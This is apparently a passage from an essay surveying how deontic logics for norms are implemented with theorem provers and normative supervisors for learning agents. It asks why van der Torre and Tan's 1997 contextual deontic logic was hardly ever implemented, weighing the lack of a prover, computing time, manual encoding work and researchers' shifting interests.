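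The merchant's situation would cause more trouble in some other logics. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, recommends a logic based on Horty's work on choice and time, and tests it on the cottage rules. In this logic, "no fence" and "if there is a fence, it must be white" are consistent as long as the owner could have avoided having a fence. If a fence is unavoidable, the logic makes it both obligatory and forbidden, which is a contradiction. The first dangerous area is also unavoidable. Shea-Blymyer remarks that people would sensibly go on painting their fences white even if every cottage had one.

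### Asking the prover in advance

Running a theorem prover at every step of training is slow. Many of the questions are also repeated, because the prover's answer depends only on the facts that the rules mention. Neufeld therefore runs the prover once for each action under each combination of those facts, and stores the number of violations in a table called a normative filter. The agent then looks up the answers.

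Building the merchant's filter took 484 milliseconds and reduced training time by 99.54% on average. For 500 rounds of training, the reported time fell from 732.62 milliseconds to 3.34, and for 3,000 rounds from 4,541.65 to 20.85. The training times may be in seconds instead, because building the filter should take only a few dozen calls to the prover, and 500 whole games with a call at every step should take much more than one and a half times as long. The percentage reduction is the same in either unit.

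The merchant's rules mention only two features of its surroundings, whether it is in danger and whether it is under attack, which gives four combinations. Twenty such features would give 1,048,576 combinations, and an agent with eight possible actions would need more than eight million entries. Neufeld notes that one could leave out combinations that never occur.

### Two operators for an existing prover

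Libal and colleagues, including van der Torre, wanted to use existing provers. They consider higher-order tools less efficient than simpler ones, and fast provers, such as MleanCoP, are available for logics that combine several modal operators. So they write norms with two operators, O for "it is obligatory that" and K for "the reasoner knows that".

The K operator handles exceptions. Suppose you must not enclose your land, but you must build a fence if you have animals. The ban then applies if you don't know of any animals on the land. Before applying the norms, the method adds whatever follows from your knowledge, such as that you have animals if you have goats, and then records everything you still don't know. If you learn that you have goats, the statement that you know of no animals disappears, and so does the ban. The logic is an ordinary one in which adding a premise never removes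 a conclusion, so the ban disappears only because an old premise has gone.

Libal and colleagues' test case has nine norms, with fines from €100 to €600. In one example, an owner of goats and herding dogs who hasn't mentioned a fence must not build one. In another, an owner of goats and a fence owes €100. They work through both examples on paper and recommend the prover MleanCoP for the last step, but they don't report running it.

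Running an implementation might have exposed a mistake. In their encoding, the norm "if you have goats, don't build a fence" applies only while you don't know whether there is a fence. By their definition, you violate a norm if it applies to you and you know that you haven't done what it requires. To violate this one, you would have to both know and not know that there is a fence, so nobody can violate it. A separate norm still imposes the fine. But they count a rulebook as coherent only if no fine follows without the corresponding violation, so the test case is incoherent.

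The repair is easy. When checking for violations, a program could ignore the clause about not yet knowing. But the mistake concerns the difference between a violated norm and one that doesn't apply, which the logic was meant to capture.

Earlier projects had also translated deontic logic into forms that existing provers could handle. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) tests whether a set of norms is consistent and whether any of them follows from the rest. Its example has the same form as Chisholm's: someone ought not to steal, ought to be punished if he steals, ought not to be punished if he doesn't, and steals. *Automated Reasoning in Normative Detachment Structures with Ideal Conditions* (2018) applies an automatic procedure to legal texts and defines a violation as something that ideally ought to be the case and isn't, but could have been. The logic is kept simple so that others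 can reuse the results.

### Deontic logics inside higher-order logic

LogiKEy takes the opposite approach and builds on a very expressive language, classical higher-order logic, which can express general statements about properties and functions as well as about individual things. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) designed it as a framework for developing a deontic logic, a set of legal or ethical rules, and concrete examples together.

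The technique treats a sentence as a property that some worlds have and others lack. "Smith kills Jones" becomes the property of being a world in which he does. The user then defines an operator such as "obligatory" by writing down its truth condition. Any prover for higher-order logic can work with the result, so nobody has to write a new prover for each deontic logic. By 2018 Benzmüller and others had applied the technique to a contrary-to-duty logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, using the proof assistant Isabelle. Farjami (2020), in a thesis at the University of Luxembourg, did the same for several deontic logics, starting with the standard one.

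No method can settle every question in higher-order logic, so a prover may search forever. Benzmüller and colleagues say their case studies suggest that this often isn't a problem.

The 1997 logic would fit easily. One line would state its truth condition, that no world violating the obligation is at least as good as a world that fulfils it outside the exception, and two more would make the ordering reflexive and transitive. So the lack of a prover, though documented, is a weak explanation for why the logic was hardly implemented, at least since 2019. It is fairly weak even for the 1990s, because the definition makes general statements only about worlds, which first-order logic can express, and general-purpose first-order provers already existed then.

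### Would it have been too slow?

A program doesn't have to go through every possible world to find out what a list of norms implies. Computing time could otherwise be a more serious obstacle, because a contextual obligation is a statement about all possible worlds, and 20 facts that can each be true or false give 1,048,576 of them.

To check whether some contextual obligations imply another one, O(a|b\c), we look for two worlds, w and v, where w fulfils the new obligation outside its exception and v violates it. If one of the original obligations prevents v from being at least as good as w, the pair is not a counterexample, and we try another.

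If no norm prevents it, we can build a model in which v is at least as good as w and any other two worlds are incomparable. All the norms are true in this model and the new obligation is false, so the obligation doesn't follow. If the norms rule out every such pair, no counterexample exists and the obligation follows.

For example, the shopper's rules don't imply that she should buy pears given that she buys apples. Let w be the world where she buys both and v the world where she buys only apples. The rule that she must buy apples or pears doesn't exclude this pair of worlds, because she obeys it in both. The rule against apples doesn't either, because she breaks it in both.

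With 20 facts, each world is a set of 20 yes-or-no answers, so the search is a logical puzzle with 40 unknowns. Programs routinely solve such puzzles with thousands of unknowns. The stricter version of the definition only adds a check that someone can fulfil the duty. The shortcut assumes that the list contains obligations but no permissions, and that no obligation occurs inside another.

More complicated formulas require the full logic CT4O. The question is then whether CT4O is decidable, meaning that some method always eventually determines whether a formula is valid. Boutilier (1990) showed in *Conditional Logics of Normality as Modal Systems* that his early logics of normality are equivalent to extensions of the modal logic S4, but the decidability of S4 doesn't guarantee that its extensions are decidable. He also proved that CT4O's axioms are complete, so every valid formula has a proof,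 but completeness alone doesn't determine when to stop looking for a proof of an invalid formula.

CT4O is decidable, by a standard argument. If a formula is false somewhere in a model, merging all the worlds that agree on every part of the formula leaves at most 2ⁿ worlds, where n is the number of parts. The formula is still false in one of them. A merged world may be both accessible and inaccessible from another, but the axioms remain true. A program can therefore check every structure up to that size and then stop. This could take far too long for a large formula, but van der Torre and Tan's examples don't need an exhaustive search.

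So computing time doesn't explain well why the 1997 logic was hardly implemented. It may be a better explanation for two additions. The thesis sometimes considers only the models in which as many worlds as possible are comparable, and the 2003 logic uses independence assumptions to narrow down the possible rankings. Looking at a pair of worlds isn't enough for either, so a simple program might have to work with the whole ordering. Nobody seems to have measured the computing time, so this is an inference.

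### Writing everything by hand

Someone also has to translate the norms into formulas, and existing systems show that this is easy to get wrong. The first version of the normative supervisor could recognise a violation only if the prover derived that a specific action was forbidden. Forbidding jaywalking therefore required the rule "if breaking the law is forbidden, then jaywalking is forbidden" instead of the natural statement "jaywalking counts as breaking the law".

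This worked for bans but not for duties that an agent can fulfil in more than one way. In Neufeld's example, the merchant can negotiate by singing or by handing over its goods. Under the old method, both actions became obligatory. Since the merchant can do only one thing at a time, each also became forbidden. With the new definition of a violation, either action fulfils the duty, and the constitutive rules can keep their natural form.

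The test case by Libal and colleagues has a smaller gap of the same kind. They infer from the presence of herding dogs that there are dogs, but their list of conceptual relations doesn't state that herding dogs are dogs. The omission doesn't affect that example, but in a longer rulebook it could stop a norm from applying without any warning.

All explicit norms have this drawback, so it can't by itself explain why people implemented other logics and not this one. The 2003 logic takes extra work because it also needs independence assumptions. With forty norms, someone has to decide for each of 780 pairs whether breaking one norm affects the other. A policy for deriving the assumptions would save most of that work, but van der Torre allowed for different policies, so a programmer would have had to choose one before writing any code. This plausibly put people off, though there is no record of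 anyone trying and giving up.

Van der Torre and Tan also state that their logic lacks time and action, but this doesn't seem to have been decisive. Defeasible deontic logic, as Neufeld uses it, can't express temporal obligations either. The learning algorithm keeps track of time and actions, while the prover receives only a description of the present situation, which includes "the merchant fights" as a fact. The 1997 logic could have been used in the same way to compare the actions available at a single moment.

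### The people who might have built it

By the time the fuller version of contextual deontic logic appeared in 2003, van der Torre was already working on two alternatives. He and Makinson had published input/output logic in 2000, and the BOID architecture had followed in 2001. His 2017 survey with Pigozzi starts with preference-based logics and then turns to logics that derive obligations from explicit norms. His later work on automated reasoning, in LogiKEy and with Libal, was meant to serve many logics.

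His change of interests probably kept the logic from being implemented, because so few other people were likely to do it. This is an inference, though the publication dates are documented. DEON, the main conference on deontic logic, received 43 submissions in 2023 and accepted 27 as full papers. Defeasible deontic logic, by contrast, had a free prover and a group of researchers who kept extending it. One of them, Governatori, helped to write SPINdle and then the normative supervisor.

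Van der Torre was also in contact with that project. Neufeld (2023) thanks him and Governatori for their guidance on normative reasoning in the acknowledgements to *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. So Neufeld could easily have heard of contextual deontic logic, but chose a logic with a working prover that runs in time proportional to the number and length of the rules.

Other researchers built languages for norms instead of provers for deontic logics. At the 2023 conference, Marina De Vos presented InstAL, a language for describing norms and the effects of agents' actions. The 1997 logic leaves out actions and their effects. A logic-programming system works out what follows from an InstAL description, in which agents can follow a norm or deviate from it. De Vos's case study checks whether business processes comply with parts of the European Union's data protection law.

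### Agents that learn their norms

All of these projects still write their norms down, but most research on ethical machines had gone in another direction by then. In the preface to the conference's 2023 proceedings, the editors, Maranhão, Peterson, Straßer and van der Torre, complain that the literature on machine ethics seems to have overlooked problems that deontic logicians know well, such as the deontic paradoxes and conflicting obligations. Neufeld makes the same complaint in a dissertation about reinforcement learning, where deontic logic "has yet to receive a meaningful place". According to Neufeld, existing methods can handle small sets of obligations and prohibitions that never conflict, but largely ignore the rest.

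These complaints come from people who work on deontic logic, and one of the editors devised the neglected logic. But the merchant is a concrete example that supports the complaints. It was trained with a single penalty for breaking the rules, which looks like a reasonable way to teach an agent to obey them, and it learned to ignore a contrary-to-duty obligation completely.

Shea-Blymyer distinguishes more generally between implicit and explicit norms. A car that learns to obey traffic laws by imitating human drivers follows them only implicitly, so nobody can directly enforce a particular law or predict how changing the training data will affect the car's behaviour. With explicit norms, one can derive the consequences of a change before making it. Logicians have used explicit norms to check designs, monitor running systems and supervise learning agents.

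Language models represent norms even more implicitly. Developers can give a model its rules in ordinary sentences, and the model can discuss what someone should do after breaking a promise without anyone having defined O(a|b). This removes much of the reason to translate norms by hand and probably makes a new implementation of an old deontic logic less attractive. But the model's answers may still be inconsistent. It might agree that a killer still ought not to offer cigarettes, then accept a differently worded rulebook that implies the opposite.

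A model could also remove one of the obstacles to using a prover by translating the norms into draft formulas. It could suggest which norms are independent of each other, and a person could correct both the formulas and the suggestions. A prover could then search for norms that nobody can break, like the one about goats and fences, before any agent has to follow them.
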